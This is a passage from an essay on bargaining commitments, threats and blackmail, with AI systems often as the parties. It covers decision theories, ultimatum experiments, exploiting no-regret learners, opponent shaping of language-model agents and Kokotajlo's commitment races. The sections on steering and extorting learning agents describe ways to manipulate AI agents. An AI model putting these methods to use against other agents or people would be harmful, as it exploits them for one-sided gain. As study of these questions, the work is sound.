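A causal AI without pride can also refuse out of concern for its reputation. Kokotajlo gives the example of a child who won't hand over lunch money to a bully if doing so would invite much more bullying. Suppose paying 10 bitcoins now would lead to further demands for the same amount, all of which the AI would pay, while refusing would prevent them. Refusing costs 100, so the AI does better to refuse if it expects at least ten further demands. It is still comparing the causal consequences of its acts,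 but those consequences now include later demands.

Kokotajlo doubts that reputation will protect very capable AI systems as well as it protects people, partly because the AI systems may face much larger threats. If publishing the secret would cost the AI 1,000 bitcoins instead of 100, it would refuse only if it expected at least a hundred further demands. He adds that such an AI may not believe that other powerful agents are waiting to exploit any weakness, and that some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than humans. But a company that uses one AI system in millions of negotiations has more reason than most people to protect its reputation, as the insurance company in Schelling's example does.

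The AI's response also depends on its beliefs. If it thinks that the mechanism has a probability *b* of working, and that paying would certainly prevent publication, it pays 10 bitcoins only if *b* is above 10%. So it might pay even if it thought the threat was probably a bluff, but not if it was almost sure. The AI may also know of a third option that the enemy hasn't considered, such as a way to disable the mechanism. A best response is the best of the options the follower actually has, and a very capable AI is likely to find options that its rival missed.

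Soares and Fallenstein call causal decision theory itself underspecified, because it doesn't say how an agent should build its model of what causes what. MacDermott and colleagues show that the model can change the agent's choice, using the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program with identical source code. If the agent models its decision as a physical event in its own hardware, it concludes that changing the decision wouldn't change its twin's, but if it models the decision as the output of their shared code, it concludes that it would. Someone who knows only that the agent chooses by causal effects therefore can't tell whether it will cooperate.

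### When being predictable attracts good offers

A reliable best-responder also attracts leaders who have something useful to offer. Suppose a supplier can build a machine that only one customer, an AI, can use. The machine costs 100 to build, the supplier wants to sell it for 110, and it is worth 130 to the AI. The supplier gains 10 if the AI buys it and loses 100 if it doesn't. The blackmailer faces the same gain and loss, so the supplier also needs to be at least 91% sure that the AI will respond as predicted, in this case by buying.

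An AI known to accept any price below 130 gets the machine and gains 20, while a customer who sometimes rejects good terms on principle may never receive the offer. The supplier would prefer to charge 129, and if it can commit to that price, the AI gains only 1. The AI still does better than with no offer, whereas Arbital's blackmailer leaves it worse off than if he had stayed away.

A causal AI's predictability works against it when the leader needs it to keep its word. In Parfit's example, a driver would gladly rescue a traveller stranded in the desert who was sure to pay him $1,000 in town. He can tell that a causal traveller will have no reason to pay once they arrive, so he drives off and the traveller dies. A leader therefore wants a causal follower when the follower only has to accept a deal. If the follower must give something up after receiving its share, she needs a contract, a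 follower with a reputation to protect, or a different kind of follower.

### Losing money to a predictor

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows that causal agents can also lose money to an opponent who doesn't show them any commitment. In the paper's main example, a seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both of them know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

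The box the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller wrongly predicted that he would leave it. That happens 25% of the time, so he pays $1 for a box that contains $0.75 on average, an expected loss of $0.25. He could avoid this loss by buying nothing.

A causal buyer buys a box anyway. Suppose he thinks she predicted he would take box 1 with probability *p*₁ and box 2 with probability *p*₂. For him, box 1 then contains money with probability 1 − *p*₁ and box 2 with probability 1 − *p*₂. Since *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to at most 1, at least one box has a probability of one half or more of containing money. He can't change what is already inside, so he values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it for $1. Once he has chosen it, he infers from his choice that the box is probably empty, and he regrets buying it.

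A leader whose commitment is observed cannot push a best-responder below his security level. This buyer's security level is zero, because he can always walk away. He falls below it on average because he has to guess a hidden move that depends on a prediction of his own choice. If the seller opened the boxes before he chose, he would see $3 in at least one of them, buy it and gain $2. This seller would therefore lose money by letting a causal follower see her move, whereas Schelling's leaders need the follower to see their commitments.

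The seller doesn't need to predict very well. If she is right 55% of the time about which box the buyer will take, she can put $2.10 in the other box instead of $3. The buyer still thinks one of the boxes is worth at least $1.05, and the seller gains about five cents per sale on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday. He knows he will buy a box and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. A buyer who uses a policy-level version of causal decision theory avoids this payment by following the plan he would have committed to on Monday. But Oesterheld and Conitzer note that he still buys a box if Tuesday's sale is the only decision. Evidential and functional decision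 theory both recommend buying nothing.

A buyer who chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict would gain $0.50 on average. But causal decision theory never requires him to toss one. He does so only when he values both boxes equally, and he is then just as willing to choose in some other way. If the seller can see him toss a coin, she can remove the money from the boxes. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program whose source code she has, she can predict its choice perfectly by running a copy.

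Oesterheld and Conitzer consider their example a devastating objection to the standard form of causal decision theory. They suggest that a cautious buyer could avoid the loss by considering several sets of probabilities and judging each box by the worst of them. A defender of the theory could reply that a true causal reasoner would make himself unpredictable, but most people seem unable to do this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by predicting its human opponents' next moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it had lost.

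## Do people and AI systems behave like the ideal follower?

A leader's gain depends on how reliably a real follower gives the best response. Economists have often tested this with the ultimatum game.

### People facing a final offer

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982 (Güth and Kocher, 2013, *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*). Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics* summarises the results. In 21 pairs, who had 4 or 10 German marks to divide, proposers offered 37% on average, and seven offered half. A week later, experienced players offered 32% on average, and only two offered half. These offers were closer to the theoretical solution, but responders rejected five of the 21.

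Later experiments found much the same. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders were also less willing to accept if they had to name their lowest acceptable offer in advance, which suggests that people are tougher when they choose a rule than when they face an actual offer.

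The offer that earns a selfish proposer the most depends on how often responders reject offers of each size. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, measured rejection rates in Slovakia. Each of 82 responders played ten rounds against different proposers. The sum to divide was 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns (about 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours' wages). Responders rejected 26% of offers below half the sum at the lowest stakes, 16% at the middle stakes and 14% at the highest.

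Slonim and Roth fitted a curve to these decisions. The table uses it to estimate how often responders reject each offer, then multiplies the chance of acceptance by the share the proposer would keep.

| Share offered | Rejected, 60 crowns | Proposer's expected share, 60 crowns | Rejected, 1,500 crowns | Proposer's expected share, 1,500 crowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 1% | 94% | 5% |
| 25% | 78% | 17% | 33% | 50% |
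| 35% | 38% | 41% | 8% | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 48% | 3.5% | 58% |
| 45% | 9% | 50% | 1.5% | 54% |

At the lowest stakes, the proposer does best by offering 45% or 50%, and expects about half the money either way. At the highest stakes, the best offer is about 35%, which gives the proposer an expected 60%. If the responder cared only about money, the proposer could keep at least 99.5%, almost twice an even split, because the smallest possible offer was half a percent. In practice, the power to make a final offer raised the proposer's expected payoff above an even split by about a fifth at the highest stakes and not at all at the lowest.

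The lowest offers do worst because refusing them costs the responder so little. A responder who turns down 5% of 60 crowns gives up 3 crowns and costs the proposer 57. But when the stake was 1,500 crowns, three responders rejected offers of 40%, and each gave up 600 crowns, or about 25 hours' wages.

Researchers disagree about how far higher stakes change this. Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, ran the game in Indonesia for up to three times what an average participant spent in a month, and found that responders were as willing to reject a given percentage offer as they were at low stakes. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, found that responders rejected equally unequal offers less often when the stakes were high. They ran the game in Indian villages and encouraged proposers to make low offers, to get enough of them to study.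 According to a summary of the experiment, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders rejected more than a quarter of proposals when the sum was about a month's income, but only one of 24 when it was about a year's. This last sample is small, but it suggests that people come close to the ideal follower when refusing costs them enough.

Practice doesn't turn people into best-responders. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled data from seven papers and found that experienced responders accepted high offers more often but also rejected low offers more often. A preference for returning good or bad treatment fitted this pattern best.

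A leader may get more if the follower thinks she has earned her position. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which participants bid in an auction for the roles of proposer and responder. Proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders did, and the money was divided in line with those prices, with responders receiving about a third. Equal splits almost disappeared. Güth and Kocher also mention an experiment in which chimpanzees behaved more like the selfish player of economic theory than people do.

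### Leaders and followers in laboratory markets

A responder in the ultimatum game can punish the proposer only by destroying the whole sum, whereas a follower in von Stackelberg's market can punish the leader mildly, by producing slightly more than its best response.

Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann published an experiment in 2001 that compared markets with a leader to markets in which both firms chose output at the same time. The margin was 24 minus total output, so the predicted outputs are twice those in the earlier example. In theory, each firm produces 8 units if they choose at the same time, while a leader produces 12 and its follower 6. Markets with a leader did produce more in total. But leaders produced less than 12 on average, and followers often punished those who tried to exploit the leader's position. Given how followers responded, leaders would have earned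 much more by producing less than the predicted 12.

The earlier market, where the margin is 12 minus total output, shows how cheap such punishment is. Suppose the leader makes 6 units and the follower makes *x* units more than its best response of 3. The two profits are then

- leader: 18 − 6*x*
- follower: 9 − *x*²

If the follower produces an extra third of a unit, the leader's profit falls to 16, which is what it would have earned without leading. The follower loses only about 1% of its own profit. A full extra unit lowers the follower's profit by 1 and the leader's by 6.

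A follower that gives way only partly can remove most of the leader's gain. Suppose that, for each unit the leader makes beyond 4, the follower cuts its output by a quarter of a unit instead of the ideal follower's half. The leader then does best by making about 4.7 units. It earns 16.3, and its gain is only about a sixth of what it would be against an ideal follower.

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's claim about unreliable observation in a game where punishment is expensive. The payoffs below are in German marks, with the leader's first, and the labels are the same as in Bagwell's example earlier.

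| | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Large** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Medium** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

A follower who answers Large with Medium loses two thirds of his payoff. Huck and Müller also chose the payoffs so that the two players never earn the same amount, which makes fairness less important. In three sessions, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds, with a new opponent each time. A fourth session had 11 of each and ran for ten rounds.

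| How often the follower's information was wrong | Rounds | Leaders choosing Large, all rounds | Leaders choosing Large, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 77% | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 83% | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 51% | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 71% | 9 of 11 |

With 10% errors, many leaders began with Medium, as Bagwell's argument predicts, but most switched to Large as they gained experience. Switching was the right choice because followers mostly trusted the reports they received. In the sessions with errors, followers who received a report of Large chose Medium in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they would always choose Medium.

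When the information was always right, followers punished Large in 8 of 77 cases. At that rate, a leader could expect about 4.47 marks from Large, compared with 3.20 if both chose Medium. She therefore kept about four fifths of what an ideal follower would have given her. Oddly, leaders chose Large less often in this session than in the one with 1% errors. Huck and Müller suspected that some leaders were bored by such a simple game and wanted a change.

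People therefore act much like the ideal follower when refusing would lose them a large part of their payoff and they don't see the leader's move as an insult. A leader who takes nearly everything, or who faces a follower able to hurt her at little loss to himself, should expect much less than the theory predicts.

### Algorithms that learn from past payoffs

Many automated systems don't calculate a best response. They try actions repeatedly and come to favour those that have paid well. Theorists judge such a learner by its regret, which compares its total payoff with what it would have earned by always playing its best single action:

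regret = max over *y* of Σ *u*(*xₜ*, *y*) − Σ *u*(*xₜ*, *yₜ*)

Here *xₜ* is the leader's action in round *t*, *yₜ* is the learner's, and *u* is the learner's payoff. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, a player can always get at least her Stackelberg payoff against a no-regret learner. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains that she can do this by playing her best commitment in every round. The guarantee applies to her average payoff over a long game, since the learner needs time to adapt.

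We can see why in Conitzer's small game, where the leader wants the learner to play Right. If she plays Up with the same probability *p* < 1/2 in every round, Right pays the learner 1 − 2*p* more than Left on average. Each time it plays Left, it adds that amount to its regret, so a learner with little regret can't play Left often. The leader doesn't have to show it a contract or persuade it that she is committed, because it learns the best response from its past payoffs.

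How quickly this happens depends on the safety margin the leader leaves. Standard algorithms can keep regret to roughly the square root of the number of rounds. For a learner with that much regret, the table shows how often it could play Left and the least the leader could expect on average.

| Probability of Up | Rounds | Largest share of rounds with Left | Leader's average payoff, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
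| 0.49 | 10,000 | 50% | 1.49 |
| 0.49 | 1,000,000 | 5% | 2.39 |
| 0.40 | 10,000 | 5% | 2.30 |
| 0.40 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 2.39 |

In the shorter game, the mixture that is almost perfect against an ideal follower guarantees the leader less than 2, which is what she would get from an ideal follower by committing to Down alone. The learner finds its best response sooner when the margin is larger.

### Getting more than the Stackelberg payoff

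Deng and colleagues show that a leader can sometimes do better against a learner than against an ideal follower. This can happen when the learner has more than two actions and is "mean-based", meaning it almost always plays the action that would have had the highest average payoff so far. The following game shows how the leader can exploit this.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
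| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Down while the follower plays Right. But an ideal follower plays Right only if the leader plays Up at least half the time, and then the leader's average payoff is at most 0. Her Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

Against a mean-based learner, the leader can play Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. For simplicity, suppose the learner always plays the action with the best record.

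| Rounds | Leader plays | Learner plays | Leader's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 2 |

After 500 rounds, Left has a record of +50, Right 0 and Middle −500. When the leader switches to Down, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds. The learner then plays Right, because Middle, though now its best response, needs the rest of the game to make up for its bad record. The leader averages 0.9 per round over the whole game.

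The learner ends with a total of 0. Always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned 0, so the learner has no regret, even though it spent 450 rounds playing an action that was plainly wrong at the time.

Swap regret, a stricter standard, reveals the mistake. It measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used it. Here, the learner would have gained 450 by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can't get more than her Stackelberg payoff from a learner with no swap regret, or from any no-regret learner with only two actions. A developer can therefore choose an algorithm that limits the leader to her Stackelberg payoff, though she can still get that much.

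The leader also has to know which commitment is best, and she may have to learn this by playing. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) measures her shortfall while she learns as "Stackelberg regret". *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that a leader can find her best strategy by testing a learner's responses, but the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of tests. In one of its games, she can find the strategy reasonably fast against any learner with no swap regret, but needs exponentially many rounds against some mean-based learners, even though mean-based learners are easier to exploit.

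The basic guarantee can also fail when there are several followers. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader gets less than her Stackelberg payoff. The paper defines that payoff by assuming that the followers reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves, but learners may instead settle into a correlated pattern of play. The paper proves that the leader can still secure the payoff from a version of the Stackelberg game in which the followers play a correlated equilibrium.

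Artificial agents can also discover how to exploit a learner, which is known as opponent shaping. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change the other agent's next learning step. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues treated the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and trained an agent to play it well. Against simple learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their agent learned the kind of extortion Press and Dyson had described.

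Marta Emili Garcia Segura, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi extended this work to language models in 2025. Their shaping agents led other language-model agents to exploitable outcomes in repeated versions of Chicken, matching pennies and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The exploited agents in such experiments are still learning while they play. An opponent can't retrain a deployed model with fixed weights in this way, although the model may still adapt to earlier parts of a conversation.

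### What reinforcement learning teaches an agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for the results of its actions. To test whether this training produces a causal reasoner, researchers use Newcomb's problem, on which the main decision theories disagree. The agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because agents that do so usually find the million.

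In 2021, James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied agents that face such problems and estimate the value of each action from past rewards. The rewards can depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. The researchers proved that such an agent can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, which uses only actions that are best given that policy.

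Suppose the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action it will draw. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability *p*, the predictor fills that box with probability *p*. The average rewards are then

- closed box only: $1,000,000 × *p*
- both boxes: $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever *p* is. The agent learns to take both, *p* falls to zero, and the agent ends up with $1,000 a round. It behaves like a causal reasoner although nobody programmed it to reason about causes.

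The result changes if the predictor foresees the particular action. With 99% accuracy, taking only the closed box earns $990,000 on average and taking both earns $11,000. An agent that compares these averages learns to leave the open box, as an evidential reasoner would. The same learning method can lead an agent to act as either causal or evidential decision theory recommends, depending on how the predictor works.

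A leader's task is easier when the follower can already see its commitment. Suppose a trained seller sees a final offer. In each such round, accepting earns it $1 and refusing earns nothing, so it learns to accept. Consistently refusing might bring better offers in other rounds, but the seller learns this only if training connects those offers to its earlier refusals. Training on separate negotiations is therefore likely to produce a seller that accepts any profitable final offer, as the leader wants.

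Bell and colleagues also found that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some environments the agent normally can't converge to it. Its behaviour then never settles. Even a leader who knows how such an agent learns can't assume that it will make the same choices next month as it does today.

### What language models say and what they do

Language models first learn from human writing, so they may pick up the human habit of rejecting unfair offers. In 2023, Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai had language models play responders with many different names in the ultimatum game. Like people, the more capable models were more likely to accept higher offers. The study tested whether models can imitate people, and the models had no money to lose. A model told to maximise profit might respond very differently.

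In 2025, Elif Akata, Eric Schulz and colleagues published a study of how language models play repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 kept defecting after the other player defected once, even if that player then cooperated. In a game where both players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones, it often failed to adapt to an opponent who alternated between the two. It could predict the alternation when asked, and it coordinated better when it had to make that prediction before choosing. So a model may correctly predict what the other player will do and still not give the best response.

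GPT-4 is several generations old, and this kind of failure may have disappeared as models became better at reasoning. If so, current models would be better at finding the best response, but a leader couldn't conclude from this that they would choose it.

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that tests ability and attitude separately. Some questions have an answer that all decision theorists accept, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case. Others ask what the agent should do where the theories disagree. AI models varied widely in their attitudes, but those that did better on the first kind of question tended to favour evidential over causal decision theory. Each model's attitudes were also fairly consistent across question types.

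This is evidence against assuming that more capable models will be causal reasoners. But it matters less to a leader than it may seem, because causal and evidential agents both pay Arbital's blackmailer. To identify a follower who would refuse, a leader would have to ask about cases where policy-level reasoning leads to a different choice from both theories, such as blackmail by a good predictor or Parfit's hitchhiker.

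The answers are also only statements, and a model could recommend taking one box in a philosophical discussion but still accept only the last dollar of surplus when negotiating for a client. None of these studies of language models tests that directly. To test it, an experimenter could give a current model a real payoff, show it a binding demand, and vary only whether the other side made the demand because it expected the model to give in. A causal follower would respond the same way in both cases.

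## How a follower can resist, and what happens when both sides commit

Once a follower has seen a binding commitment, he can only choose the best response still available. He has more options earlier, while the leader is still deciding whether committing would be worthwhile.

### Acting before the threat

Schelling advises a party that expects a threat to act first, because a threat can't prevent something that has already happened. If the act takes time, the party can commit itself to finishing it. For example, an army can begin an invasion with an advance force too small to win but with too much face to lose by withdrawing. The main force can then prepare without giving the other side a reason to make a threat.

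Small institutional rules can protect people from threats in the same way. A police officer who carries numbered, unerasable tickets writes down a car's licence number before speaking to the driver, who then has nothing to gain from a threat. Yale protected its instructors by forbidding them to change a grade after recording it. A legislator who fears pressure to settle for his second choice can vote early to eliminate it. He may prefer one of the remaining two options so strongly that nobody bothers to threaten him.

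Another defence is to be out of reach, since a racketeer can't sell protection to someone who is never at home. Schelling suggests, as a perhaps impractical example, a law that would immediately confine a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to ask for a ransom. Negotiators can be out of reach on a single subject. If two countries are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars, one might want to threaten to raise another tariff as punishment, but it has to delay the threat if the other country's delegates have no authority to discuss other goods.

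A party can also share the risk. In the blackmail example, publishing the secret would cost the AI 100 bitcoins, so it pays 10. If an insurer had agreed beforehand to cover 95 of that loss, the AI would refuse any demand above 5. The insurer would then have a reason to pay the blackmailer itself, so the policy would have to forbid that.

Finally, a party can look too stubborn to give in, or unable to understand the threat. Real stubbornness or ignorance may convince the threatener better than pretending would. But if he isn't convinced and commits himself anyway, both sides lose.

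All these defences have to be in place before the other side commits. Schelling says that when the messenger arrives with a committed threat, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town".

### Causal agents can bind themselves too

An AI that reasons causally can follow this advice, because binding itself early has good consequences. Arbital gives an example based on Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor fills the boxes, a causal agent would pay $10 for an assistant with a gun who will shoot it if it takes both boxes. Once the boxes are filled, it would pay another $10 to make the assistant leave. Arbital treats this reversal as a sign of irrationality. A bargainer that reasons this way therefore needs a commitment it can't later pay to undo.

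In the blackmail example, an enemy who can see that the AI has locked itself into refusing won't build his mechanism, so the AI would pay up to 10 bitcoins for the lock. But the lock can't deter an enemy who has already built the mechanism. Suppose the AI thinks an enemy has already built one with probability *m*, and that if not, an enemy will build one soon unless the AI locks itself in.

| What the AI does | Expected loss in bitcoins |
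|---|---|
| Stays unbound | 10 |
| Binds itself to refuse every threat | 100*m* |
| Binds itself to refuse only later threats | 10*m* |

Refusing everything is better than staying unbound only if *m* is below 10%. Refusing only later threats is at least as good as either alternative, whatever *m* is. A causal AI would therefore choose a lock with a starting date and keep paying enemies who committed earlier. It would pay even an enemy who studied its program before it had the lock, foresaw that it would pay, and built his mechanism for that reason. A policy-level AI would refuse to pay him.

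A responder can gain a lot by committing before a final offer arrives. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), a proposer and a responder can each commit visibly, at a small cost, to a minimum share. The proposer gains nothing by committing, because she could make the same offer without paying for a commitment. The responder foresees that she won't commit, so he commits to the largest share she would still give him. In a game with a single offer, he takes the whole surplus, which would have gone to her if neither could commit.

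People who can commit first demand less than theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing, so theory predicts that a responder who could commit first would demand €10. Responders instead demanded about half, and they were less aggressive than proposers in an ordinary ultimatum game. In the late rounds, almost no deals failed, while ultimatum players still lost a significant amount to rejected offers. When both sides could commit at the same time, proposers also committed, contrary to the theory, and both sides settled around an even split.

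### Refusing by policy

A policy-level agent can refuse low offers without a device that locks it into refusing. A causal proposer who knows that the responder will reject anything below $9 offers $9. But this works only if the proposer knows the responder's rule and has no similar rule of her own. If she will never offer more than $1, neither gets anything. Even two agents who want a fair division would get nothing if the responder insisted on $5 and the proposer thought $4.99 was fair and would offer no more.

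A responder who accepts everything does no better, because a proposer who predicts this will offer very little. Arbital describes a rule between these extremes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the developers of functional decision theory, suggested informally. The responder always accepts what he considers a fair share and accepts lower offers only some of the time, with probabilities set so that the proposer can't gain by making them.

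Suppose he thinks $5 is fair and she offers a smaller amount, *q*. She keeps 10 − *q* if he accepts, so accepting with probability *p* gives her an expected (10 − *q*)*p*. This equals $5, her payoff from a fair offer, when *p* is 5/(10 − *q*). To make low offers slightly worse for her than fair ones, he raises that fraction to a power just above 1:

*p* = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

The table rounds the probabilities to whole percentages, as Arbital does.

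| Offer | Chance he accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 | $1.70 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 | $2.90 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 | $3.80 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 | $4.50 |

The responder bears almost all the cost of a low offer, but the proposer has no reason to make one. The responder refuses a $4 offer 17% of the time, close to the 20% that Slonim and Roth estimated for people offered the same share at their lowest stakes.

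The rule also reduces the losses from honest disagreements about what is fair. If the proposer offers $4.90 because she thinks it is fair, the responder still accepts about 98% of the time. But if each thinks they deserve $6, she offers $4, he accepts only about 66% of the time, and they waste a third of the money on average. An earlier proof by Stuart Armstrong partly inspired the rule. It showed that no bargaining solution with certain properties can avoid all waste.

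The same method works in Arbital's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the leader demanded 7 per three rounds instead of the 6 that full cooperation would give her. A follower who thinks 6 is fair can accept with probability 74% and otherwise always defect, which leaves the leader with 3. The leader then expects 7 × 0.74 + 3 × 0.26 = 5.96, slightly less than she would get from full cooperation.

The rule doesn't determine what is fair, and Arbital concedes that deriving a standard of fairness from first principles may be impossible. A responder might try to gain by raising his standard to $6. If the proposer still offers $5, he accepts about 80% of the time, so his expected payoff falls from $5 to $4. But a causal proposer who knows his new standard will offer $6, because that leaves her $4, while offering $5 gives her slightly less than $4 on average. The rule therefore discourages excessive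 demands only when the other side is also willing to refuse them.

The rule also requires the responder to reject an offer when the draw calls for rejection, even though accepting $4 would then be better for him than getting nothing. A causal responder would ignore the draw unless he had bound himself beforehand. And if the proposer doesn't know about the rule, it can't influence her offer, so he loses money by refusing and gains nothing in return.

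### When both sides commit

When Schelling's bargainers swear binding oaths by letter, each has to consider whether the other has already sworn to an incompatible price. A bargainer who visibly can't receive letters has an advantage, because an oath from the other side can't deter them from swearing their own. The other bargainer can avoid a deadlock only by holding back.

If both sides commit, both would benefit from ending the deadlock, but each way of ending it favours one of them. Schelling adds that people who recognise this danger may be reluctant to commit at all.

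*Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) shows how serious the danger of deadlock can be when commitments are irrevocable and have a small cost. Two of the equilibria resemble those of Chicken, with one party taking the whole surplus. In the only equilibrium where both parties behave alike, deadlock is likely, even though both know the size of the surplus and that the other is rational.

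Real commitments often fail, and *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) was the first paper to model this formally. In the setup, as described in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), each party announces a demand before knowing the penalty for backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each party learns its own penalty, but not the other's, and decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer.

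Suppose Anna and Ben have $10 to divide. Each publicly demands $6, and each commitment has a 20% chance of holding, independently of the other. When a commitment fails, the person who made it can back down without penalty. If both back down, they split the money evenly.

| Which commitments hold | Probability | Anna gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4% | $0 | $0 |
| Only Anna's | 16% | $6 | $4 |
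| Only Ben's | 16% | $4 | $6 |
| Neither | 64% | $5 | $5 |

Each expects $4.80, so both would do better by agreeing on $5 each from the start. But if Ben demands only $5, Anna can gain by committing to $5.50. Ben would still back down whenever he could, and they would split the difference between their demands if neither commitment held, so she would expect $5.04 even with a 4% risk of getting nothing.

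But they can't demand much more than $6. Suppose Anna's commitment has failed and she expects Ben to back down if his has failed too. Sticking to $6 gives her an 80% chance of getting $6, which averages $4.80. Backing down gives her $5 if Ben also backs down and $4 if he doesn't, which also averages $4.80. If each had demanded $7 instead, sticking to it would give her an average of $5.60 and backing down only $4.60. Ben would face the same choice, so they could no longer count on each other to compromise.

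Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, analyses this model for commitments that rarely hold. If they hold with probability ε, solving his conditions for the $10 example gives a demand of

5 + 5ε

for each party. When ε is 10%, both demand $5.50 and reach a deadlock 1% of the time. As ε approaches zero, both demands approach $5, which is Nash's bargaining solution in this case. With no power to commit at all, any division can be an equilibrium, as in the house sale. A very small chance that commitments will hold is therefore enough to settle the division.

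When one party's commitments are more reliable than the other's, the result is determined by the ratio of the probabilities that each party's commitments hold. If Anna's commitments hold twice as often as Ben's and they are otherwise equally good at haggling, her share approaches two thirds as both probabilities shrink. Tatur also finds that raising the penalty for breaking a commitment often doesn't help, provided the penalty is sometimes high enough to prevent backing down.

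This fits negotiations that open with slightly incompatible positions and end in compromise. In 2015, the German union IG Metall demanded a 5.5% pay rise in one region, employers offered 2.2%, and the two sides agreed on 3.4%.

Other assumptions produce much more extreme demands. Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, as Dutta describes it, fixes the probability that each commitment succeeds, and a party whose commitment fails must back down. Both parties then demand everything. In the example above, suppose Ben has demanded the whole $10. If only Anna's commitment holds, she gets whatever she demanded, and her demand makes no difference in the other three cases. She therefore has no reason to ask for less than $10. The chance of deadlock is still only 4%, but one party now leaves with nothing almost a third of the time.

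In Dutta's version, where backing down either costs nothing or costs more than the whole surplus, deadlock is possible whatever the probability of the high cost. If that probability is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock. But the risk can disappear if intermediate costs are also possible and each party learns both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. A larger demand then makes the other side more likely to hold out, because it has less to gain from conceding. In this setting, deadlock never occurs if both parties face the same uncertain cost.

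When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule also affects whether commitments waste some of the surplus. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that an equilibrium with such waste always exists if agreement must be unanimous, but never exists under a majority or supermajority rule.

### Commitment races among AI systems

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that AI systems may face a worse version of this problem. An AI might be able to edit its code so that it can't change its mind, which a person can't easily do. Such systems would gain by learning more about the world and each other before committing. But each also gains by committing before the others do, so they may make permanent commitments while they still understand very little. Kokotajlo compares such systems to a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents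 gave her candy but, fortunately, couldn't bind herself to do it.

Good intentions may not prevent a clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies heavily but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could hope to get.

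The two definitions can conflict. For example, suppose Anna can get any payoff *x* up to 10, and Ben can then get 20 − 2*x* or 10, whichever is smaller.

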